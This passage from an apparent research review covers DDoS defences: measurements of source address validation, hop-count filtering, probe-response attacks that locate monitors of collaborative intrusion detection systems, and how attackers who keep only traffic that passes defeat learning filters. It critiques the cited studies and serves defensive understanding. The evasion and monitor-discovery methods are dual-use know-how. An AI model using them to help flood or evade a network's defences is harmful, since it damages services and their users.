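Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because many operators also appear not to use a check that would protect their own networks. It drops packets that arrive from outside with source addresses from inside the network. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of this check in 66.6% of the roughly 38,000 IPv4 networks tested, and consistent use in only 3.9%. Upkeep and the fear of dropping legitimate packets presumably discourage operators. The check would also do little for a flooded web server, because the addresses worth forging are those of its regular visitors, most of whom are outside its network.

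The IETF is working on replacements but has so far mostly described the problem. It published Qin and colleagues' statement in October 2026, according to the working group's page, *Source Address Validation in Intra-domain and Inter-domain Networks (savnet)*. In November, the companion statement on checks between networks was still under review, and the documents on how new checks might work were still drafts. At a meeting in July, the group also heard proposals for monitoring whether checks work after operators install them, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

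### How many networks check

It is hard to test from outside whether a network lets forged packets out, so researchers usually have a volunteer inside the network run a program that sends some. Beverly and colleagues used this method in the Spoofer project, which CAIDA now runs. The volunteer's computer first contacted a control server over an ordinary connection, then sent packets with several kinds of forged source address to about 30 receivers around the world. Each packet carried an identifier, and the computer sent five copies in case some were lost for reasons other than filtering. The control server compared the packets sent with those that arrived. Ordinary packets, sent before and after, confirmed that the route was working.

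Their 2009 results, from about 12,000 tests, are now mainly of historical interest. Of the clients that could test their provider's filtering, 31% could forge an arbitrary routed address. Among the others, 77% could still forge an address within their own /24. That would help a sender evade a block on a single address, but not a history filter that groups addresses by /24, because the prefix stays the same.

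The filters that Beverly and colleagues found were also better at stopping the less useful forgeries. Among clients able to spoof, about 98% could use a publicly routed address, but only about 20% could use a private address, which is reserved for local networks. The researchers saw no improvement over four years of measurements.

Later volunteer tests found similar rates. In the Internet Society's *Improving Technical Security* (2013), the project's team estimated that about 25% of networks permitted spoofing. CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* has the newest figures, from tests run over the past year. Of 777 IPv4 networks tested from a directly connected machine, 202 (26%) let out at least some forged packets, and 143 of those did so in every part that volunteers tested. Of 842 networks tested over IPv6, the newer version of the protocol, 29% let out at least some. The networks tested differ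 from year to year, so these figures can't establish a trend, but they give little reason to think that the problem has gone away.

Most volunteers sit behind network address translation, in which a home or office router replaces the source address on outgoing packets with its own. This often stops forgery by accident. When CAIDA includes those tests, it counts 1,559 of 2,686 IPv4 networks as blocked by the translation, which doesn't show whether the provider checks source addresses. Because of the translation, many hijacked home computers can send an attacker's traffic from their own address but can't forge anyone else's.

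In January 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues found no outbound checks in 85.8% of 2,648 IPv4 networks, far above CAIDA's 26%, and consistent checks in only 11.0%. The difference from CAIDA's figure probably comes more from method than from any change in the networks. The researchers combined volunteer tests with remote measurements that rely on misconfigured devices inside a network. Such a device forwards a request from outside without replacing its source address, so the packet leaves the network under an address that doesn't belong there. One remote method can identify networks that fail to check but can't confirm that a network does check, because the lack of an answer may mean only that the network contains no such device. As a result, networks that fail to check are overrepresented in the sample.

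Their IPv6 results show how much the choice of method affects the estimate. Volunteer tests are the only way to measure outbound IPv6 checks, and in those tests 80.5% of 481 networks consistently checked source addresses. Volunteer samples have the opposite weakness, since people who install a tool to test for spoofing may be more likely than average to use well-run networks. The true share for IPv4 is probably somewhere between the two estimates, but neither sample is good enough to determine where.

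An attacker needs only one or a few networks that let forged source addresses out, and doesn't need to know what share of networks do. The Spoofer team made this point in 2013. Wang, Li and colleagues counted 2,272 networks without any visible outbound check.

A network that checks outbound source addresses may still let its users forge many of them. Among the IPv4 networks where Wang, Li and colleagues could measure how finely these checks worked, about a quarter confined senders only to a /16 or larger block. A sender there can choose from at least 256 /24 prefixes. If some of the server's regular visitors use the same provider, that could be enough to find a prefix with a good record in a history filter that works by /24.

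Networks can take years to stop letting out forged packets. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), a monthly notice to North American network operators, lists one network that first let them out in September 2016 and was still doing so nine years later. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists it among six networks that appear to have fixed the problem that month. Continued measurement is now less certain because the project's funding has lapsed and it depends on donations, according to CAIDA's *Spoofer* website.

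### Checking the distance a packet has travelled

A server that can't rely on other networks can itself look for signs of forgery. The best-known method is hop-count filtering, which Wang, Jin and Shin first presented in 2003. They reasoned that a forger can copy an address but can't change the number of routers between their own machine and the server. Collins and Reiter included the method in their comparison, and it helped B-root against forged copies of familiar addresses.

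The server infers how many routers a packet has passed through from its time-to-live field, a counter that each router lowers by one. Operating systems start the counter at one of a few standard values, and few machines on the internet are more than 30 routers apart. A packet that arrives with a value of 112 therefore probably started at 128, the next standard value up, and passed through 16 routers.

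Normally the filter records the usual distance for each group of addresses and drops nothing. When it detects an attack, it drops packets whose distance doesn't match the record. It updates the record only from completed TCP connections, so that an attacker can't gradually corrupt it with forged packets.

Wang, Jin and Shin estimated how well this should work. Let α_h be the share of the server's client addresses that are h routers away. A forger at distance h who picks client addresses at random will match the record with probability α_h, so the filter catches a share 1 − α_h of the forged packets. If n machines at distances h_1, ..., h_n each send an equal part of the flood, the filter catches

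Z = 1 − (1/n) × (α_{h_1} + ... + α_{h_n}).

Using more machines doesn't help the attacker much, because the average of their α values can't exceed the largest one. In measurements from 47 places on the internet, the most common distance typically accounted for about 10% of addresses, and never more than 15%. The filter should therefore catch close to 90% of forgeries even when the attacker is at that distance.

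This estimate assumes that the server has a complete and correct record, that routes don't change, and that attackers leave the counter at its standard starting value. The last assumption is the weakest because the sender writes the starting value, just as they write the source address. The sender can't change the distance, but they partly control the number the server uses to infer it. Wang, Jin and Shin acknowledge that a determined attacker might build a good enough record of distances to evade the filter.

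### How well the distance check held up

In 2016, Backes and colleagues tested the method under more realistic conditions. They studied services without a handshake, where the server can't wait for a TCP connection to learn a client's distance. Their server instead sent test messages to each claimed source and read the counter on any replies. To collect legitimate traffic, they ran a public time server for 48 hours and received packets from 543,514 addresses. To collect forged traffic, they ran a decoy that looked useful for reflection attacks and received packets under 5,616 claimed addresses in 96 hours.

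Among clients that answered directly, the measured distance matched the distance indicated by their own packets in only 26% of cases, but it was within one router in 92% and within two in 97%. Many of the small errors occur because a home router often answers in place of the computer behind it, and the router is one step closer to the server.

A usable filter therefore had to accept any traffic within two routers of the expected distance. Backes and colleagues estimate that such a filter could block over 75% of spoofed traffic while passing 85% of benign traffic. Accepting five distances instead of one helps explain why the share of spoofed traffic blocked is lower than the earlier estimate of 90%. If the most common distance accounts for 10% of addresses, five neighbouring distances could account for up to half.

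Errors in distance caused only part of the loss of legitimate traffic. Even after measuring neighbouring addresses, Backes and colleagues had no distance for 8.4% of clients, and for about another 5% the measurement was off by more than two. An operator could admit clients with no measurement, but that would also admit packets forged with unmeasured addresses. Measuring also creates traffic, and Backes and colleagues warn that a server that sent many test messages for every incoming packet would itself be carrying out a kind of reflection attack.

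A more damaging result is that a forger could predict the expected distance, which the check assumes they can't know. Backes and colleagues predicted it from public data, without access to the server's network or to that of the person being impersonated. They report that 56.3% of their predictions on 593 paths were within the two-router tolerance of the measured distance, although the counts they print add up to 64%. Either figure is far above the estimated share of ordinary spoofed traffic that gets through, which is under 25%. They didn't send forged traffic through a working filter, so these figures measure how predictable the distances are, and the success rate of a real attack could differ.

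Backes and colleagues conclude that attackers can bypass any defence based on this counter. That seems right for reflection attacks, because the team's predictions were much more accurate for some servers than for others, and an attacker can choose among many servers. Someone attacking a particular website can't choose a more predictable target, so the check may remain useful there as one layer among several. It should still stop many forgers who don't try to match the distance. More than 99% of the packets that reached the decoy seemed to have started from the same counter value, which suggests that few senders in 2016 were trying to disguise it.

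Neither the distance check nor source address validation stops attacks from a hijacked machine, because the packets carry that machine's own address and have travelled the expected distance.

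## How a sender learns what the detector decided

An attacker can try many source identities by forging them, but the replies go to the forged addresses. Hijacked machines let the attacker receive replies but provide far fewer identities. An attacker who wants to test forged identities therefore needs another way to learn what the detector decided.

Network engineers have long known that forging a source address limits what an attacker can do. In *DDoS attack vs. Spoofing of Source Address*, part of a mailing-list discussion of why floods were moving from forged addresses to hijacked machines, Huitema (2006) wrote that spoofed attacks "have to be dumb" because they can only send single packets without expecting a response or establishing a session. He thought floods from real addresses were much harder to defend against. Another participant pointed out that someone with hundreds of thousands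 of hijacked machines doesn't need to find out which networks let forged packets out.

### Who can forge an address and still hear the reply

Whether an attacker can receive replies meant for someone else depends on where they are in the network. *A Taxonomy and Comparative Analysis of IPv4 ID Selection* (Daymude, Espinoza and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three positions. An off-path attacker receives none of the traffic between two other machines. An on-path attacker receives a copy of it, and an in-path attacker can also change it.

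Most people who can forge a source address are off-path. *Off-Path Hacking* (2013) says an attacker can get onto the path by listening to wireless traffic, manipulating the internet's routing, or taking over a device along the way. It argues that such attacks are more common than many people believe and often go unnoticed. But someone listening to one wireless network sees only the replies to addresses on that network. To test identities from all over the internet, an attacker would need to see traffic close to the target, and anyone with that access may have easier ways to do damage.

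An attacker can also avoid the conflict by using the addresses of machines they control, as the spammers described earlier did, but then each extra identity requires another machine.

Researchers have also found side channels, which are indirect signs that let an off-path attacker infer what other machines are doing. Daymude and colleagues describe how operating-system developers have spent decades closing one family of them, but *Off-Path TCP Exploits* (2025) shows that new ones still appear.

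### What the sender can observe

Feedback can take several forms, and most of them reach only the holder of the source address.

| What the sender observes | What it may mean | Does it reach someone who forged the address? |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit refusal | The filter or the server rejected the traffic | No, it goes to the forged address |
| No reply | The filter dropped the traffic, the network lost it, or the server was too busy to answer | No, because the forger hears nothing in any case |
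| A slow reply | The filter is throttling the traffic, or the network is congested | No |
| A published alert | A detector flagged the traffic | Yes, anyone can read it |
| Nothing that depends on the verdict | The detector alerts only its operator | No |

The meaning of a refusal depends on who sent it. If the server behind the filter refuses a connection, the request must have passed the filter. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore count any answer from the destination as a pass, even a refusal, and count silence as a block. They assume the filter sits between the internet and the target and drops or throttles whatever it flags. Their attacker sends from hijacked machines, so the attacker receives the answers.

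Li, Chang and Chan (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of DDoS Attacks on Statistical Filtering*, make a similar assumption about filters that judge packets by header fields, including the source address. They note that a sender can't find out what happened to every packet, but that TCP handshakes and acknowledgements provide feedback for a large class of them. A sender who forges the source address normally doesn't receive this feedback.

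Even under good conditions, a sender learns at most whether each probe passed, and cannot tell a probe that the filter almost accepted from one that it rejected outright. Some attacks on machine-learning models get more information from the model's confidence score, which shows whether a change to the input brought it closer to passing.

### Silence is weaker evidence than a reply

A reply shows that a probe got through, but a missing reply could have other causes. Suppose a filter drops a share f of an attacker's probes, and a share m of the rest go unanswered for some other reason. The probability that the filter caused a given silence is then

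f / (f + (1 − f) × m).

If the filter drops half the probes and 2% of the rest go unanswered, the filter accounts for 98% of the unanswered probes. If half of the rest go unanswered because the server is overloaded, the filter accounts for only 67%.

This matters for the history filters described earlier, because some of them reject unfamiliar sources only when the server is overloaded. Before the flood, these filters admit everyone, so a probe can't reveal which sources they will later prefer. During the flood, they reject unfamiliar sources, but the overloaded server may also fail to answer sources that the filter admitted.

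Liu and colleagues tested how much unreliable feedback would hurt an attacker who uses it to disguise traffic. With 5% noise, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points. With 30% noise, it fell further but did not collapse. An attacker can evidently tolerate some errors, at least in the laboratory, where the team ran published detectors on public datasets. Errors from an overloaded server may be harder to tolerate, because the server can leave many probes in a row unanswered.

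### Can an outsider get a verdict at all?

Many studies of attacks on learned detectors assume that the attacker can find out what the detector decided. In *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022), by Zolbayar, Sheatsley and colleagues, the attacker sends trial flows and labels each one by analysing the detector's response. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020) suggests that an acknowledgement packet could serve as the response. But that packet comes from the destination, so the attacker can infer the decision from it only if the detector can block traffic.

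elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, doubt that outsiders can query these detectors, as they do in their 2026 study. Some threat models solve this by letting the attacker take control of the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that someone with that much access could find a way through by plain trial and error, and that the problem would no longer be one of machine learning. They consider blind changes to traffic, which need no feedback, more practical, though the results are inconsistent. They do leave open the possibility that an attacker could query a detector through a side channel.

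The review *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) calls it unlikely that a real attacker could freely query a deployed detector. *SoK* (2023), a review of realistic attacks on network detectors, also calls full access to the model and its feedback highly unlikely, but assumes that the attacker will know whether a particular attempt got through. That assumption is reasonable for an intruder who needs a working connection and will notice whether it works, but much less so for someone sending a flood under forged addresses.

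Apruzzese and colleagues describe three situations in which an attacker could learn verdicts:

- The network automatically blocks whatever the detector flags. This is common, but the attacker has to know that the detector is behind the blocking and that it applies to their kind of traffic. Otherwise, an ordinary firewall rule could explain why a probe failed.
- The attacker can read the detector's logs or console. Normally only the administrator has access to these.
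- The organisation uses a commercial detector, and the attacker buys a copy. They can then test it privately as often as they like, but they have to find out which product the target uses, pay for it, and imitate the target's network.

A private copy of the detector would be of little use against a filter that judges traffic by source, because such a filter relies on its record of the target's own visitors, which the copy lacks.

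If none of these situations applies, the attacker can only wait for an administrator to react, which Apruzzese and colleagues call unreliable because it may take a long time. A lack of reaction is also hard to interpret, since the detector may have passed the probe or nobody may have read the alert.

### Alerts that anyone can read

Some collaborative intrusion detection systems publish their alerts so that researchers and operators can follow new attacks. In these systems, monitors in many networks report suspicious traffic to a shared service. DShield, the best-known service of this kind, helped detect the Code Red worm early. These services try to keep the monitors' addresses secret, because an attacker who knew the addresses could flood the monitors or write malware that avoids them.

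A sender who recognises their probe in published alerts knows that a monitor received and flagged it, even without getting a reply. In principle, this works whatever source address the probe carried. In a probe-response attack, the attacker sends recognisable probes across the internet and uses the published alerts to work out which addresses belong to monitors. Lincoln, Porras and Shmatikov introduced the idea in 2004. The next year, Bethencourt, Franklin and Vernon estimated from simulations that a complete search would take 3 days on a very fast connection and 34 days on a slow one.

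In *On Probe-Response Attacks in Collaborative Intrusion Detection Systems*, Vasilomanolakis, Stahn and colleagues tried such attacks on two working systems. One was TraCINg, which their institute runs. They found all of its monitors in less than 19 hours, using about 3.6 billion probes. They checked the result against the institute's records and found no false identifications.

The other system was DShield, where Vasilomanolakis and colleagues identified 1,932 monitors in about 35 hours. They probed these addresses again and found no mistakes, but had no complete list to check for monitors they had missed. DShield had claimed about 500,000 monitors ten years earlier. The researchers think that the number had changed or that many monitors were behind firewalls, and DShield's operators agreed. The experiment therefore shows that public alerts exposed some of DShield's monitors, but not what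 share of them.

The search was also conspicuous, because the port that the probes used became the most attacked port in DShield's public statistics. Vasilomanolakis and colleagues warn that someone could distort the statistics this way to draw attention away from a real attack.

As a countermeasure, they propose that the service should publish fewer alerts when it suspects a search. Normally each reporting monitor raises several alerts an hour. A search sets off a great many monitors at about the same time, most of them only once or a few times, so the number of alerts per reporting monitor falls towards one. If r is the measured ratio and R is the threshold below which the service suspects a search, it publishes each alert with probability

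(r − 1) / (R − 1).

They set R to 3. The service would publish half of its alerts at a ratio of 2 and a quarter at 1.5.

In a simulation with 500,000 monitors scattered among about 288 million addresses, the search found only 31% of the monitors, but the service published 62% fewer events. In another version, where the service watched for a rise in the number of different ports under attack, the search found 27% of the monitors and the service published 70% fewer events.

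Both versions protect most of the monitors but make the service much worse for its legitimate users. They also leave many monitors exposed, since 31% of 500,000 is about 155,000. The protection may be weaker against a more careful attacker, because the simulated one didn't change tactics when alerts began to disappear. Vasilomanolakis and colleagues list stealthier searches as future work.

The live tests are still the best evidence here that a sender can use a deployed system's output as feedback, but they did not involve forged identities. On DShield, the researchers sent probes from their own addresses, which made the probes easy to recognise because the reports list the source of each attack. They learned where the monitors were, but not which sources a filter would favour. A company that filters traffic to its own website has no comparable reason to publish its verdicts.

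### "Silent probing"

Ennaji and colleagues claim that an attacker using a method they call "silent probing" does not need to see the detector's verdicts. The attacker records ordinary details of network traffic, such as packet lengths and times, then sends slightly altered traffic and watches how the detection system behaves. Statistical tests identify which features seem to cause a reaction, and the attacker changes those features in the real attack.

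The method depends on five signs of a reaction: response time, packet loss, processing delay, and the detector's use of processor time and memory. A sender might be able to measure the first two from outside, but outsiders can't normally see processor and memory use. An attacker who could read them would already have some access to the machine that runs the detector, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method respects "strict black-box" conditions. The method also assumes that the attacker is somewhere they can capture the traffic, which removes much of the difficulty that a distant forger faces.

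Ennaji and colleagues targeted a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated traffic with more than 16 million flows. They don't describe taking these readings from a live network or a running detector, so the experiment can't establish that the five signs would be available, or clear enough to use, in a real network.

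It is also doubtful that signs such as processor use and delay reveal the verdict. A random forest does about the same amount of work on a flow whether or not it flags it. The tests picked out four features: a flow's duration, total packets, packets per second, and bytes per second. Heavier traffic makes almost any machine busier, so these features could affect processor use and delay even if the detector passed everything. A convincing test would have compared the readings for flagged and passed traffic of the same volume.

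Some of the statistical evidence is also weak. Ennaji and colleagues treat packets per second as an important influence on processor use, but they cite a p-value of 0.24, well above their own threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, so a low value counts as evidence of an effect.

The main results look dramatic:

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
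|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.25% | 48% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 97% | 48% |
| Share of attacks caught | 97% | 44% |

The last row matters most to an attacker, because it means the share of false accepts rose from 3% to 56%. The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the two columns don't seem to describe the same mix of traffic. If the measures have their usual definitions, the figures before the attack fit a test set in which about one flow in eight was malicious, while those afterwards fit one in which half were.

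The figures also imply that the detector wrongly flagged less than 1% of legitimate flows before the attack and about 48% afterwards. An attacker who alters only their own traffic can't make a fixed detector flag other people's traffic. The published pseudocode appears to alter every flow, including the legitimate ones, which would explain the rise. If so, part of the fall in accuracy comes from changes that no outside attacker could make.

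Ennaji and colleagues also call the method "undetectable". To support this, they ran an Isolation Forest, a general-purpose anomaly detector that flags records it can separate from the rest with only a few random splits of the data. It caught 16% of the altered traffic. Its score for ranking altered traffic above normal traffic was 48%, where guessing would give 50%.

An Isolation Forest works best when anomalies are rare. Ennaji and colleagues trained theirs on both normal and altered traffic, and its reported scores imply that a little under half of the test traffic was altered. If the training data had a similar mix, the altered traffic wasn't rare, and the detector would likely miss it.

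The Isolation Forest was not set up to detect probing either. According to elShehaby and Matrawy's review, defences that detect probing usually examine sequences of queries for suspicious patterns. The silent prober sends a long series of slightly different packets and takes readings after each one, and the recorded series appear to run to 5,000 readings. Such a defence might detect this pattern, but Ennaji and colleagues didn't test one.

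## What happens when attackers keep only the traffic that passes

An attacker who can tell which probes got through can stop sending what the filter blocked and send more of what it passed, without understanding the detector. The earliest formal analysis of this tactic seems to be a 2005 study by Li and colleagues of filters that judge packets by header fields. In *Poisoning Online Learning Filters*, Tann and Chang (2021) still called it the most relevant earlier work, though Chang co-authored both studies.

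### Two filters with the same detection rate

Suppose two filters each stop 90% of an attacker's probes. The first filters by source prefix alone, so a prefix that passes once will pass every time. The second ignores the source and blocks each packet at random with 90% probability. If the attacker sends one probe from each of 1,000 prefixes, about 100 get through either filter. If the attacker then sends only from the prefixes that got through, all of the new traffic passes the first filter, but only about 10% passes the second.

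Keeping only the traffic that passes doesn't help an attacker against the coin-toss filter, which admits 10% of traffic at random, because passing once has no bearing on the next attempt. But that filter also blocks 90% of customers, since it doesn't distinguish them from attackers. A useful filter has to admit some kinds of traffic more readily than others. An attacker who can send those kinds will find them by keeping what passes.

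Many filters fall between these extremes. For example, a filter might admit packets from a tenth of the attacker's prefixes 55% of the time and packets from the rest 5% of the time, which means it also stops 90% of probes at first. The table shows the share of attack traffic that passes each filter as the attacker repeatedly keeps only the prefixes that passed.

| Filter | First attempt | After one selection | After two selections | In the long run |
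|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict fixed by source | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Some sources favoured | 10% | 32.5% | 51.5% | 55% |
| Coin toss | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The gain from one selection has a simple formula. Let m be the average chance of passing across the attacker's prefixes, and v the variance of that chance from prefix to prefix. After one selection, the share that passes is

m + v/m.

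A detection rate gives only m, so two filters with the same rate can offer very different protection, depending on how much their verdicts vary between sources. A detection rate measured on unselected traffic overstates the protection against an attacker who gets feedback. In this example, the fixed-verdict filter's detection rate falls to zero after one selection.

Selection matters less to an attacker who needs only one success. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. If a randomised classifier is right with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N, which shrinks as N grows. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time. They compared the two using an image classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy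 copies of each picture. Repeated attempts did not help the attacker when the noise stayed the same, but the classifier's accuracy fell with more attempts when each one used fresh noise.

The coin-toss filter is worse by that standard, because an intruder who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of getting through at least once. However, an intruder with many identities can do just as well against the fixed-verdict filter by trying 22 different prefixes once each. The choice between the filters matters more when the attacker sends a flood and needs much of it to arrive.

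### The best rule for a known attack

Li and colleagues modelled a filter that protects a server with limited capacity. The filter looks at a combination of header values in each packet, such as its length, its time-to-live and its source prefix. Call that combination s. The model has four parts:

- Q(s) is the normal profile, the share of legitimate packets that have the combination s.
- A(s) is the share of attack packets that have it.
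- Â(s) is the filter's estimate of A(s), which may be wrong.
- D(s) is the policy, the probability that the filter admits a packet with the combination s.

The false-accept rate, a, is the sum of A(s) × D(s) over all combinations. The false-reject rate, b, is the sum of Q(s) × (1 − D(s)). Li and colleagues score an attack by a + b. A filter that ignores the headers and admits a fixed share c of all packets has a = c and b = 1 − c, so the attack scores 1. Any higher score means the operator would do better dropping packets at random.

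The filter must also keep the total traffic within a cap. If attack traffic arrives at r times the normal rate, and the server can take w times the normal rate, then

r × a + (1 − b) = w.

If the filter's estimate of the attack is exact, so that Â = A, the best policy is to calculate A(s)/Q(s) for every combination and drop those with the highest ratios until the remaining traffic fits under the cap. Dropping a combination with a ratio of 20 removes twenty times as large a share of the attack as of the legitimate traffic, so it frees a lot of capacity for each customer lost. Li and colleagues found that the same policy is best whether the operator wants to minimise a + b, the total number of errors, or false rejects alone. This is because the cap ties the two error rates together, so a policy that lowers one also lowers the other.

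Two of the filters described earlier use versions of this rule. Tann and colleagues compared normal traffic with the mixture that arrives during an attack. If k is the malicious share of that mixture, the mixture's probability divided by Q(s) is k × A(s)/Q(s) + (1 − k). This increases with A(s)/Q(s), so their filter drops traffic in the same order as the rule. The other is the history filter, which drops the prefixes with the smallest normal shares. It matches the rule when the attack spreads evenly over all sources, because A(s) is then constant and the ratio is highest where Q(s) is lowest.

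Under the best policy against a known, unchanging attack, D(s) is either 0 or 1 for every combination except possibly the one at the cut-off. The filter therefore gives almost all traffic a fixed verdict, which allows attackers to succeed by keeping only the traffic that passes.

Li and colleagues also point out that a filter which favours some packets over others can do worse than random dropping if attackers learn its policy. Let a be the chance that an attack packet gets in and b the chance that a legitimate packet is dropped. Legitimate packets get in with an average chance of 1 − b, so at least one combination of packet attributes must do at least that well. If the attacker sends only that combination, a is at least 1 − b, and a + b is at least 1, which is the value random dropping gives. They conclude that the policy has to be kept secret. But an attacker with reliable feedback can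 find the favoured combinations without knowing the policy, by trying many and keeping those that pass.

### Guessing the attack wrong

At the start of an attack, the filter has no measurements of A and must use a guess. Li and colleagues used two recordings of real traffic to simulate what happens when that guess is wrong. The filter learned its normal profile from 15 minutes of traffic, about 8.6 million packets, on a trans-Pacific link in April 2004. The attacker had only a ten-minute recording made at an Indianapolis router in 2002, so any imitation of normal traffic had to be based on traffic from a different network.

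Attack traffic arrived at ten times the normal rate, and the filter admitted traffic at twice the normal rate. With these numbers, the cap equation becomes a = (1 + b)/10. Even a perfect filter would admit 10% of the attack, because attack traffic would fill the capacity left over after all customers were admitted. A filter that rejected every customer would admit 20%.

The tests used three kinds of attack traffic, all with random source prefixes. In the first, every header value was equally likely. The second used only a short list of values that are common on most networks, and the third imitated the Indianapolis recording. The table shows the share of legitimate packets that the filter rejected for each pairing of guess and attack.

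| Actual attack | Filter expects all values equally | Filter expects common values | Filter expects imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 0.0% | 49.6% | 0.0% |
| Common values only | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Imitation of another network | 7.1% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

The filter rejected almost no legitimate traffic when its guess was right. It rejected almost half when it wrongly expected common values, but never more than 1.2% of legitimate packets when it expected an imitation. Both guesses were clever, but only the first did the kind of harm that Li and colleagues warn a clever guess can do if it is wrong.

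The narrow list of common values probably caused the problem. If the filter treats only those values as possible in attack packets, it gives every other value an attack probability of zero and admits packets with those other values first. Most packets in the other two attacks would have had at least one value that wasn't on the list. Ordinary customers often send packets with common values, and the filter dropped those packets first.

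These results are also kind to the filter in one respect, because none of these attackers chose source prefixes that would look familiar.

### Senders who keep changing their traffic

A filter could correct a bad estimate by measuring the attack while it is under way. This works if the attack stays the same, but senders can change their traffic. Li and colleagues tested this without giving the attacker any feedback, so forging source addresses would not have hindered the attacker.

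Li and colleagues divided time into slots of, for example, five minutes, during which the policy stayed fixed. The attacker changed the mix of header values in every slot, but the traffic still averaged out to the same imitation of the Indianapolis recording. At the start of each slot, the filter updated its estimate from the last few slots, called the learning window. They made the filter an ideal learner, with an exact record of what the attacker had sent in every slot in that window.

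The filter still did badly with short windows. When it learned only from the previous slot, it rejected as much as 35% of legitimate packets on average and admitted about 14% of the attack. A filter that always assumed all values were equally likely would have rejected only about 7% of legitimate packets, because changes in the traffic mix would not have affected it. The learning filter did worse than this fixed filter for any window under about 20 slots. With a window of five slots, it did worse than random dropping in some slots.

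The filter's guess is again too narrow. After each slot, it predicts more of what it has just seen and treats everything else as safe, and then the attacker sends something else. A longer window helps because it eventually covers all the attacker's variations. With a 40-slot window, the filter took about 20 slots to learn them all, or an hour and 40 minutes at five minutes a slot. Li and colleagues say automated filters matter mostly in the first few hours, before a human expert can respond, so the filter would spend much of that time still learning the variations.

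Li and colleagues also tried a more cautious filter that averaged its learned estimate with the original guess that all values were equally likely, so no value had an attack probability of zero. This greatly reduced the damage with short windows, but for at least the first ten slots the filter still did worse than one that didn't learn. It also did badly in occasional slots even after learning for a long time. They advise that a filter should learn slowly, though this also gives a steady attack longer to do damage.

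### Senders who can see what passed

With feedback, the attacker did far more harm. In this simulation, the attacker first sent 100,000 packets imitating the Indianapolis recording, again with random source prefixes, and learned which ones the filter admitted. In each later round, the attack traffic had the same mix as the packets that passed in the previous round. The total stayed at ten times the normal rate.

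After the fifth round, the filter rejected nearly 100% of legitimate traffic, and its false-accept rate was close to 20%, the most the cap allowed. This was worse than random dropping, which would have rejected 82% of legitimate packets and admitted 18% of the attack.

The false-accept rate is misleading here because the attack was ten times the size of normal traffic. The filter stopped 80% of the attack, but the 20% that got through still filled the server's whole capacity.

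Selection can make the filter drop almost all legitimate packets. Suppose the attacker ends up sending only header combinations found in 5% of legitimate packets, and the filter rates these combinations as the safest. Packets with these combinations arrive at 10.05 times the normal rate of all traffic, but the server can take only twice that normal rate. The filter admits 19.9% of them, which fills the server's capacity, and drops everything else. It therefore admits only 19.9% of that 5%, or about 1%, of legitimate packets.

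Li and colleagues suggest that the operator could hinder selection by keeping the initial false-accept rate as close as possible to its minimum of 10%, though they think this would be very hard in practice. The suggestion looks weak because selection succeeded in their earlier test of the same attack and filter, where the rate was already 10.3%. Even at the minimum, a tenth of a huge flood gets through, which gives the attacker plenty of packets to choose from.

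A more serious gap is that the filter in this test treated the attack as using all values equally throughout. It tightened its cut-off to stay under the cap, but Li and colleagues describe no update to its estimate of the attack. An attack concentrated on a few combinations should, by their own rule, be easy to stop once the filter has measured it. In the example above, the filter could block those combinations completely and lose only 5% of legitimate traffic, and the attacker would then have to switch to others. Li and colleagues conclude that learning filters are vulnerable to probing unless they adapt much faster than the attacker. That is plausible given how poorly the filters learned when senders kept changing, but they don't report a test in which both sides adapt and the attacker also gets feedback.

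### What the simulation takes for granted

The simulated attacker uses random source prefixes and still learns what happened to every packet, which a real attacker forging addresses normally can't do. An attacker using their own addresses could still select packets by length, TCP flags and other values they control. Li and colleagues don't separate the effect of the source prefix from that of other header values, so their result doesn't show how well this more realistic attacker would do.

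Using hijacked machines would solve the feedback problem, but the attacker would then gain much less from selecting sources that pass. Suppose someone controls 1,000 machines, all sending as fast as they can, and a fixed-verdict filter admits traffic from 100 of them. Switching off the other 900 raises the share of attack traffic that passes from 10% to 100%, but no more traffic reaches the server. The attacker would benefit only if the remaining machines could send more. A forger could send the traffic of all 1,000 machines under the 100 prefixes that pass, so ten times as much would get through.

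Lost replies would do the attacker little harm. If a reply goes missing, the attacker wrongly discards an identity that works but doesn't keep one that fails, and they have plenty of others to choose from. Penalties for failed probes would hurt more. Tann and Chang assume that an attacker can make only a limited number of probes before the filter blacklists their address, whereas the attacker in the 2005 simulation can fail any number of times without penalty.

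Several other simplifications affect the size of the result:

- The filter treats header values as independent. It multiplies the share of packets with a given prefix by the share with a given length, and so on, so it can't notice an odd pairing of values that are common separately, such as the mismatches that hop-count filtering looks for. A filter that modelled combinations might be harder to fool, but it would need much more data.
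- Both recordings come from links that carry traffic for many networks. The regular visitors to a single website would probably form a narrower group, which would make random prefixes easier to reject.
- Legitimate traffic never departs from the normal profile, and the filter adjusts to the cap instantly. A real filter would do worse on both counts.
- Every packet counts the same, although losing the packet that opens a connection does more harm than losing one from the middle.

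Some of these simplifications favour the attacker and others favour the filter, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The direction of the effect is more certain, because it follows from keeping only the traffic that passes, as long as the filter's verdicts are stable and the attacker can see them.

### When changing the traffic costs something

In the simulation, the attacker can switch to any combination of header values without weakening the attack. Real attackers may have to make their attack less effective to adapt to the classifier. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) note in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* that very few earlier studies had considered this trade-off.

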